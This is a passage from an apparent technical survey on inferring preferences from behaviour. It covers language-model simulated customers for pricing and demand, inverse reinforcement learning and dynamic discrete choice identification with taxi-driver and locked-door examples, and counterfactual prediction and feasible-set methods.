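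The simulated customers did not resemble the individuals they were meant to represent. In a pricing task, the language model used descriptions of particular people in the Philippines to predict what each would pay for improved cocoa liquor. Its average error was 22.44 pesos, compared with 23.11 pesos when each prediction was matched to a randomly chosen person's answer instead. The simulated answers still led to better prices than random guesses did, mainly because they tended to end in 0 or 5, as real people's answers do.

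The third task was to decide how many pairs of trousers the retailer H&M should stock. The language models received a description of each item and the past demand for 100 other items. On average, their decisions were about as good as those based on the pooled demand for all 300 items, but their worst decisions were better.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, also used sales data for H&M trousers. They asked GPT-5-mini how likely each of 50 types of customer was to buy a product at various prices, adjusted the answers to fit sales of 60 products, then predicted daily sales of 40 others. The average error was 1.38 sales a day, compared with 1.44 for both a model based on embeddings and the language model without the adjustment.

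That is an improvement of about 4%, on products that were new to the fitted model but already on the market. All 100 were among H&M's most popular trousers, and the data left out days without sales. Huang and Wang also report that their method finds prices that earn over 90% of the best possible revenue after very few sales. But they simulated the true demand in that test with their own fitted model, so it doesn't show how well the prices would work with real customers.

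Simulated buyers can also respond to things that have nothing to do with the product. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed vision models pictures of store shelves and asked them to choose a product by its letter. When they painted over the products in gray, one model still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, whereas choosing evenly among the letters would have given 9.0%. A correction reduced this to 13.9%. Without one, a company testing a new package could mistake the effect of its letter label or shelf position for demand.

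### Features nobody has chosen or declined

Describing products in more detail helps when a new product has a feature that some existing products also have but analysts hadn't measured. If existing books differ in how suspenseful they are, reviews may capture the difference, and past choices can then show how much readers value suspense. But if no existing product has a feature, past choices don't identify how much people value it, however well an analyst describes it.

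Longer descriptions can even make the span condition harder to meet. Ten books differ from each other in at most nine independent directions, while one of the image embeddings that Compiani and colleagues used contains 512 numbers. A new book will almost certainly differ from the ten in some other direction. When researchers compress the embeddings, they keep only directions in which the existing books differ. If they describe the new book in the same compressed form, they discard its unique features and so assume that readers place no value on them.

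Language models are different because they bring in outside information. The town's residents have never chosen or declined a train, but people elsewhere have, and many have written about it. A language model trained on such writing might help the council if the town's residents have similar tastes, but the council can't check that assumption against its records of bus and car trips. For a feature that nobody anywhere has used, the text contains only people's guesses about whether they would like it.

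## Which reward functions fit an agent's behaviour

Many choices affect which options a person will have later. A taxi driver who leaves the center of town for a quiet suburb gives up fares now and also decides where she will look for passengers an hour later. To learn what she values, an observer has to separate the immediate appeal of an action from the appeal of the options it leads to.

Economists study such behavior with dynamic discrete choice models. Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of new policies, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which has rarely changed, while computer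 scientists mostly want to train machines from human demonstrations, because it is hard to write down a reward for a task like scrambling an egg. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### A taxi driver with two locations

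The standard model of such choices is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in. The driver is either in the center or in the suburb.
- The actions are what she can do. Each hour she can wait where she is or drive to the other location.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Here, waiting always keeps her where she is and driving always takes her to the other location.
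- The reward function gives a score to each action in each state. The score covers everything she cares about, such as fares, fuel and how much she likes the area.
- The discount factor, γ, is the weight she gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 in an hour counts as 9 now.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

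Suppose the driver's reward is 3 for an hour of waiting in the center, 2 for an hour of waiting in the suburb and 0 for driving either way. With γ = 0.9, waiting in the center forever is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30. If she starts in the suburb, driving to the center and staying there is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and waiting in the suburb forever is worth 20. Her optimal policy is to go to the center and stay. If γ were 0.5, driving to the center and staying there would be worth 3 and waiting in the suburb 4, so she would stay in the suburb. An observer who overestimated her patience could therefore mistake her impatience for a preference for waiting in the suburb.

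IRL reverses this calculation. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, usually assumes a discount factor, and looks for reward functions that explain the policy. We assume the policy is known exactly, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward function is an identification problem.

### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The simplest gives the same reward for every action in every state. All policies then earn the same total, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects one reward function, but the observed behaviour doesn't favour it over the others that fit.

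Rescaling also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Doubling all the driver's rewards doubles the value of every policy. Adding 1 to every reward raises every total by 10, which doesn't affect her choices either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the driver could go home whenever she liked, an extra reward for every hour at work could make her stay longer.

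A less obvious change is potential shaping. We assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 0 in the center and 10 in the suburb. Driving to the suburb then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. In the table, "total" means the value of taking the action once and then following the optimal policy.

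| State and action | Original reward | Original total | Shaped reward | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center, wait | 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Center, drive to suburb | 0 | 24.3 | 9 | 24.3 |
| Suburb, wait | 2 | 26.3 | 1 | 16.3 |
| Suburb, drive to center | 0 | 27 | −10 | 17 |

The best action in each state is the same as before, although the shaped rewards look very different. Leaving the center now earns three times as much as waiting there, and leaving the suburb carries a large penalty. Along any route, the potential she gains on arriving in a state cancels when she next acts there, so the shaping terms add up to −Φ of the state where she started. Both totals in the suburb therefore fall by 10.

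*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change except rescaling is guaranteed to preserve it.

In a single environment, many other changes to the rewards can preserve the agent's behaviour. If we keep the driver's other rewards fixed, her reward for waiting in the suburb could be anything up to 2.7. Waiting there for an hour before leaving would be worth that reward plus 24.3, compared with 27 for leaving at once. The reward has no lower limit, as with any declined option.

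These ambiguities don't affect our predictions of what she will do in the same circumstances, but they can when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks send anyone who tries to leave the center back into it. Under the original rewards, the driver waits in the center, earning 3 an hour. If we assign the shaped reward of 9 to the act of leaving, we predict that she will keep trying to leave all day, even though that 9 came entirely from the potential of the suburb, which she no longer reaches.

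### An agent that doesn't always choose the best action

If an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, its choices show both which action is best and how much better it is than the others, whereas a perfect optimizer's choices show only which action is best.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual, and V(s) be the expected total from state s before the agent chooses. As in the logit model, suppose the probability of each action is

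π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

λ measures how random the agent's choices are. When λ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. Economists usually attribute the randomness to passing likes and dislikes that the observer can't see, while IRL researchers often assume that the agent receives a bonus for varying its actions. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that the two assumptions lead to the same behavior.

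Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits such an agent. In this model,

V(s) = λ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

so the choice probability simplifies to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives

λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E means the expected value. Substituting this and rearranging gives

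R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The policy determines the first term. But we don't observe V, and Cao and colleagues show that any function v can take its place. If we replace V with v in the formula for R, then R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). When we put this into the equation for V, we get v(s), because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. So v solves that equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. This means that v is the agent's value function under this reward, and π is its policy.

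Suppose the driver waits 80% of the time when she is in the center and 40% of the time when she is in the suburb. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all three columns of rewards predict exactly this behavior:

| State and action | V equal to 0 in both | V higher by 10 in the center | V higher by 10 in the suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center, wait | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Center, drive to suburb | −1.61 | 8.39 | −10.61 |
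| Suburb, wait | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| Suburb, drive to center | −0.51 | −9.51 | 9.49 |

In the second column of rewards, she prefers waiting an hour in the center to waiting an hour in the suburb, and in the third she prefers the reverse. The columns differ only by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

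We can also see the ambiguity by counting. The driver has four unknown rewards, but her policy has only two independent probabilities, one for each state. If we know λ, two numbers remain free, the values of V in the center and the suburb. If we don't, we could also double both λ and all the rewards without changing her behavior.

Researchers often assume values for some of the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how this normalization selects one reward function from all those that fit. If we assume that driving earns 0 in both directions, the formula gives a reward of about 0.87 for waiting in the center and 0.11 for waiting in the suburb. But these figures are wrong if the driver finds one direction more unpleasant than the other, and we can't tell from her policy whether she does.

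Some IRL methods select a reward function less explicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that a common version assumes that an action's probability depends only on its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that V is the same in every state, as in the first column, so where an action leads has no effect on the agent's choice.

### A second discount factor or environment

Cao and colleagues show that we can often recover the rewards, up to an added constant, by observing how an agent with the same reward function behaves under a second discount factor or in a different environment.

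Suppose a second driver has the same rewards and the same λ but cares only about the current hour, so her γ is 0. Her choices depend only on immediate rewards. If she waits in the center half the time, waiting and leaving must have equal rewards there. Let D be the first driver's V in the center minus her V in the suburb. According to the formula,

R(center, wait) − R(center, drive) = ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.9D.

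Setting this to zero gives D ≈ 1.54, which determines all the differences between rewards. The reward for waiting in the center is 0.85 higher than for waiting in the suburb. The reward for leaving the suburb is 1.83 lower than for leaving the center, so the assumption that both are 0 was wrong.

The result also predicts that the second driver will wait in the suburb 73% of the time. If she doesn't, no reward function fits both drivers, and at least one of our assumptions is false.

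The roadworks would provide the same information about the first driver. If both actions leave her in the center, her choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards.

Observing behavior in a second environment doesn't always narrow down which reward functions fit. Consider a commuter who chooses between the car and the bus each morning, on sunny and rainy days. Her behavior can show how much she prefers the car to the bus in the rain, but not how much she dislikes rain, because her choices don't affect the weather. Observing a less patient commuter, or one in a rainier town, would not change this.

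The general condition concerns functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where γ̃ and Ẽ refer to the second discount factor and environment. If this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant, the two sets of observations identify the rewards up to a constant. Otherwise, a change in V for one agent can offset a change in V for the other, so that different rewards still fit both. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if actions have sufficiently varied effects. But if the two cases are almost the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

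Two people with identical rewards and known, different discount factors may be hard to find. A deadline is a more practical source of variation. Suppose the driver's shift ends at a known time, and she doesn't care where she finishes. She has no reason to consider where her action leads in the last hour, but she does in the hour before. If her rewards don't change from hour to hour, we can identify them up to a constant from her choices in the last two hours of many shifts.

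### Comparing types of data

Researchers can also infer rewards from people's judgments about which of two sequences of actions is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies each type of data by the changes to the reward function that would leave the data the same, however much we collected. The table leaves out rewards for steps the agent could never take, which none of these data reveal.

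| Type of data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| A policy that favors better actions, with known randomness | Potential shaping, and changes that preserve each action's average reward |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
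| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences of any length | Rescaling, and in some environments other changes that preserve the order of rewards |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because errors are more common when two sequences are close in value. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, with a noise setting of 1, a person who compares an hour worth 3 with an hour worth 2 picks the better one 73% of the time. If the better hour is worth 4, she picks it 88% of the time. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better hour every time in both cases, so we learn only the order.

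With this classification, we can compare how informative two types of data are. The first is at least as informative as the second if every change to the reward function that leaves the first the same also leaves the second the same. We can also tell when an ambiguity is harmless. For example, if we only want to train a machine to act optimally in the environment we observed, we can ignore potential shaping, because it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

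Combining two types of data narrows the set of possible reward functions if each type rules out some that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues found that, in a single environment, most types leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. They also caution that their results assume people's errors follow the model exactly, which is unlikely. The estimated size of the rewards depends entirely on how often people make mistakes, so it will be wrong if the model of those mistakes is wrong.

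### Letting the experimenter choose the environment

An experimenter could deliberately change an agent's circumstances instead of waiting for them to change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y must be rewarding too.

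Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the transitions needs very few experiments. They assume that each state has its own reward and that the agent always behaves optimally. The procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst.
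2. Measure every other state against these two. The agent can stay in a state for good, or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state or the best. By adjusting the odds until the agent switches, the experimenter finds where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

For 100 states, this would take about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to measure all the others to within 1% of the range. The experimenter can eliminate every ambiguity except that the scale remains arbitrary and that an agent indifferent between all states could behave in any way.

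Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many mazes they tried gave an estimate that was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and report that this works well.

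These experiments offer the agent new options, as a trial train service does for travellers. The experimenter can identify the rewards only by knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### Separating wants from planning

Every method so far assumes some link between what people want and what they do, such as always choosing the best option or deviating from it only at random. Without such an assumption, we cannot infer anything about what someone wants from their behaviour alone.

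Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy. If the taxi driver always goes to the center and stays there, all of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To be in the center | She chooses the best policy for her goal |
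| To avoid the center | She chooses the worst policy for her goal |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit, whatever her rewards |
| To perform exactly the actions she performs | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since a planner can ignore the rewards. Adding more environments doesn't help, because we can extend each explanation to cover them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

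The ambiguity matters most when a machine is supposed to act on the driver's behalf. Whatever it does, some reward function fits her behavior and makes the machine's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

### Whether simplicity can settle it

We cannot reliably rule out the second and third rows of the table by preferring the simplest explanation, although both rows look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, and they show that the contrived explanations are also short. We can add a few lines to the shortest program for any explanation that fits, including the true one, so that it computes the driver's policy and presents that policy as a fixed habit. The habit explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one. We can reverse both her goals and her planning by adding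 just two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is probably much longer than the simplest one. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

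A strong objection to the conjecture is that human behavior is itself complex, so a long explanation that includes people's real goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it does, and could construct this law from the true ones by adding a few lines, yet most people still think simplicity is useful in physics.

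The argument about reversed goals is harder to answer. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But switching to another programming language can change the lengths by more than ten bits, and we can't tell from the driver's behavior which language to use. The choice between explanations also matters more here than in physics, where two theories that make the same predictions are equally useful. A machine that acts on reversed goals would do the opposite of what the driver wants.

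Another response is to use data to learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by learning a model of the demonstrator's planning along with the rewards. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the approach required replacing an exact planning method with an approximate one that a computer could learn, and this replacement lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

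Even knowing the type of bias may not be enough to infer an agent's preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers someone who uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t and fits human behavior better than a constant discount factor. Joining a gym gives her a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits give 30 one step after she exercises. Before she joins, joining now and exercising at the next step is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers to do both. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents who don't discount at a constant rate, behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the rewards to determine which policy is optimal.

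Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning. They note that people often agree when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we already share such assumptions. For example, if the driver takes a wrong turn and swears, most of us would infer that she didn't want to go that way. We would be assuming that her swearing is a better guide to her goals than her steering, which a record of her routes could not confirm.

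## Rewards for states and actions the agent could not reach

Suppose an agent stands outside a room and earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays there. Going in takes one step, which earns nothing, and each step inside earns r. The agent chooses optimally with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying outside forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and going in and staying there is worth 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 9r. An observer knows all of this except r.

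If the door is locked, the agent stays outside and collects 10 whether a step inside is worth 100 or −100, so its behavior puts no upper or lower limit on r. Once someone unlocks the door, the agent will go in if 9r is more than 10, that is, if r is above about 1.11. A record from the locked period, however long, doesn't show whether r is that high.

If the door was open all along and the agent stayed outside, it declined to go in, so 9r is at most 10. r therefore has an upper limit of about 1.11 and no lower limit.

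### What a declined action reveals

The upper limit applies to the total value of the declined action, including everything it leads to. Suppose we also don't know the reward e for the step through the doorway. If the agent stays outside, we learn only that e + 9r ≤ 10. Each step inside could be worth 100 if e were −890 or lower. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, in states an optimal agent could visit but doesn't, the rewards can take any values, as long as the rewards for the steps leading there are low enough to keep the agent away.

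If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, how often it goes through an open door also shows how 9r compares with 10. If the door is locked, the agent can't go through it even by mistake. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited data on such an agent's movements would not restrict the possible rewards for steps it could not reach.

The observer has to know which doors were locked, as with the menus in the town. An observer who wrongly believes the door was open will conclude that r is at most 1.11, when r could have any value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

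### Why rewards that fit equally well can disagree elsewhere

While the door is locked, r = 0 and r = 5 are interchangeable, but they lead to different optimal policies once it opens. Smaller changes than opening a door can cause the same problem.

One such change is in the agent's patience. With a discount factor of γ, the agent goes through an open door if r is more than 1/γ. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 stays outside, r is at most 2, so r = 0 and r = 1.5 both explain its behavior. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would stay outside if r = 0 and go in if r = 1.5. Skalse and colleagues therefore define the harmless changes to a reward function relative to one discount factor and one set of transition probabilities.

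Changing the transition probabilities can be worse. Suppose a taxi driver waits at a stand where half the passengers go to the airport and half to the harbor, and she returns to the stand after either trip. Her choices may reveal that a trip is worth 2 to her on average. They can't show how much each destination is worth, because she doesn't choose her passengers. All three rows of the table fit her behavior:

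| Reward for an airport trip | Reward for a harbor trip | Average now | Average if 90% go to the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| −96 | 100 | 2 | −76.4 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity affects every action whose transition probabilities change. We can pick any average reward for each of these actions in the new environment, and some reward function will produce those averages while fitting the old behavior as well as the true reward function does.

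The theorem requires rewards to depend on where an action leads, and it allows them to be arbitrarily large. If the airport's share rose only to 51%, and no trip could be worth more than 10 or less than −10, the new average would lie between 1.84 and 2.16. Limits on the size of rewards can therefore narrow the range of possible averages after a small change, but they don't help much with an option the agent never had.

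### Error that more demonstrations cannot remove

Observing an agent in several environments can narrow down its rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound the loss when a machine acts on the inferred reward in a new environment. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second is a bias that depends on how much the parts of the reward that the old environments didn't reveal affect the best behavior in the new one. For example, if a door was locked in every old environment, more demonstrations there would not reduce the bias from not knowing the reward behind it.

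They tested this on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose from ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The researchers then measured its largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Loss when the ten environments differed by similar amounts | Loss when some differed much more than others |
|---|---|---|
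| All from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| From each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| From the environment expected to be most informative | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Inferring a reward from demonstrations in only one environment did worse than copying the agent's actions, which gave losses of 0.151 and 0.200. Choosing environments carefully helped most when some were much more unusual than others.

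In a second experiment, the environments were 100 mazes with three rewarding squares, and the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked all three. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the squares it could reach were all equally rewarding. The learner still needed other mazes to find out how rewarding the blocked squares were.

### Predictions that don't depend on the missing rewards

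Economists face the same problem when they use dynamic discrete choice models to predict the effects of a new policy. They call these predictions counterfactuals. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out when a prediction is the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices, and so can be made without knowing the true one.

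They assume that the random part of people's choices has a known distribution. The rewards for one action, J, can then take any values, and the observed choices determine the rewards for all the others. If R_J lists the rewards for J in every state, the rewards for action a are

R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and we can calculate b_a from the observed choices and transitions. Adding any list of numbers z to R_J and A_a z to each R_a leaves predicted behavior the same.

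A counterfactual is identified exactly when these additions also make no difference in the new environment. If an addition raises the rewards for J by z̃ after the policy change, it must raise the rewards for every other action a by Ã_a z̃, where Ã_a is the matrix A_a recalculated for the new environment. If the policy changes rewards nonlinearly, this must hold for every small addition.

The condition gives different answers for different policies:

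- **Removing an action.** The prediction is identified if the remaining actions keep their rewards and transitions, because the matrices for those actions don't change. If some states disappear along with the action, it depends on where people end up instead.
- **Adding an action.** In the simplest case, the new action's rewards must be a weighted average of the existing actions' rewards, plus a known amount, and its transition probabilities must be the same weighted average of theirs.
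- **Changing only the transitions or the discount factor.** Every A_a must stay the same, which is rarely true.

For example, suppose a dispatcher offers the taxi driver a known fee to let a coin toss decide whether she waits or drives to the other side of town. We can predict how often she would accept if we also assume a distribution for her random liking for this new option. Going into the locked room fails the test because no existing action leads there. We can therefore predict the effect of locking a door from behavior while it was open, but usually can't predict the effect of unlocking it. The rule for new actions is a dynamic version of the span condition for new products, with an added requirement about where the action leads.

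### A subsidy for new firms

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays to enter, pays a fixed cost while it operates, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its choices don't identify all three amounts, so researchers usually assume one is zero.

| | True values | Scrap value assumed to be zero | Fixed cost assumed to be zero |
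|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with entry costs cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three columns differ only by potential shaping, so they fit the firm's past choices equally well. They also give the same prediction for the subsidy of 0.9, because predictions about adding a known amount to a reward are always identified. A 10% cut in the entry cost is the same policy if that cost is 9, but the researchers don't know the true cost. If they estimate it at −0.5, the cut makes entry less attractive, while at an estimate of 113.5 the cut is worth more than 11.

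Real data on American farmland gave a similar result. One model assumed that farmers incur no switching costs when they leave a field unplanted. Another replaced this assumption with data on land resale prices. If a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, its price directly measures the value of being in a given state. The resale prices contradicted the assumption. Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, which is a response that choice data can identify. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which a fertilizer tax might cause.

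When a counterfactual is not identified, economists can still bound it. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to compute these bounds and narrow them with mild assumptions.

### Reporting every reward that fits

Computer scientists have also begun to report the feasible set, which is the set of all reward functions that fit an agent's behavior. This is harder if the observer has only a fixed collection of recordings and doesn't know what would have happened after actions that nobody took.

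Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *Offline Inverse RL* that no amount of such data will generally reveal the exact feasible set, because whether a reward fits can depend on where the untried actions lead. They therefore report two sets, a smaller one of rewards that fit wherever the untried actions lead and a larger one of rewards that fit for at least one possibility. They prove that these are the tightest limits the data can provide.

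Suppose the agent outside the room has never tried the door, and we don't know whether trying it would leave the agent outside or take it into the room. Staying outside is worth 10. The table shows the value of trying the door once under three candidate rewards.

| Reward for trying the door | Reward per step inside | Value if the agent stays outside | Value if the agent gets in | Does the reward fit? |
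|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | Only if the door is locked |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 14 | No |

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, sorts candidate rewards into these three groups. It allows for sampling error, so with high probability the smaller set contains only rewards that fit and the larger set contains all of them. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score for how badly a reward fits in the best and worst cases. For the second row, the agent would lose nothing by staying outside in the best case and 17 in the worst.

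To learn where untried actions lead, the observer needs recordings of someone whose actions vary more than the expert's. If the only recordings are of an expert who always takes the same action in each situation, every reward in the smaller set gives that action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. For example, suppose a student always studies instead of going to parties. The recordings don't rule out that a party would leave her exactly as well prepared for her exams as studying does, so the only rewards certain to fit are those that make studying at least as enjoyable as a party. More recordings of her studying could not confirm the obvious explanation, that she studies now for the sake of a better future, though it remains possible.

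Some methods instead narrow the feasible set by assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a common approach that requires actions the expert never took to be worse by a fixed margin. The paper extends this requirement to actions that none of several imperfect demonstrators took. If the agent has declined an open door, a margin of 0.1 for every untried step lowers the upper limit on r from 1.11 to 1. The agent's behavior provides no evidence for this reduction.

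### Choosing when many rewards fit

Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever minimizes the worst-case loss across the whole set. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this rule to estimate how much better one policy is than another for someone whose rewards we don't know.

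The algorithm can combine demonstrations by people who act within a known distance of the optimum, comparisons between two sequences of actions, and comparisons between two policies. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state.
2. Search all the rewards that fit the evidence for the ones that make the first policy's advantage over the second as large and as small as possible.
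3. Report the midpoint of these two values as the estimate, and half the distance between them as the largest possible error.

Suppose r lies between −1 and 3. Going into the room is then between 19 worse and 17 better than staying outside, so the estimate is −1 and the largest possible error is 18. With only two policies, the sign of the estimate also gives the minimax-regret choice, which here is to stay outside. If r could be as high as 4, the estimate would be 3.5 and the minimax-regret choice would be to go in. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which keeps their ranges finite.

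They prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the best achievable worst-case error by at most a small amount that the user chooses. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies all the evidence with some margin.

The algorithm also needs recordings of both policies in the environment where we want to compare them. If nobody has ever gone through the door, it has no recording of a policy that does. To use demonstrations, it must also be able to explore the demonstrator's environment freely, because we can't tell whether someone acted well without knowing what the alternatives would have led to.

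Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, and a road with three lanes. Each position can contain a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, and Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true value is 0.39. The algorithm received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of action sequences. It also received the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the test didn't involve estimating these from data.

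Under the rewards that fit the six pieces of evidence, the answer ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reported 0.2, which could have been off by at most 0.82 and was actually off by 0.19. An algorithm that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could have been off by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

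## From small stakes to large ones in human choice

Researchers can afford to watch many people choose between small sums of money, but they often want to know how people would choose when much more is at stake. The size of a payoff is a characteristic of an option, like the length of a train trip. If an observer has only seen someone choose among payoffs from $0 to $100, any estimate of how much that person values $10,000 depends on what the observer assumes about amounts above $100.

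### Utility above the largest observed payoff

In expected utility theory, the standard model of risky choice, each amount of money x has a utility u(x), and a person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If u(x) = x, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 50, so the person prefers it to $40 for certain.

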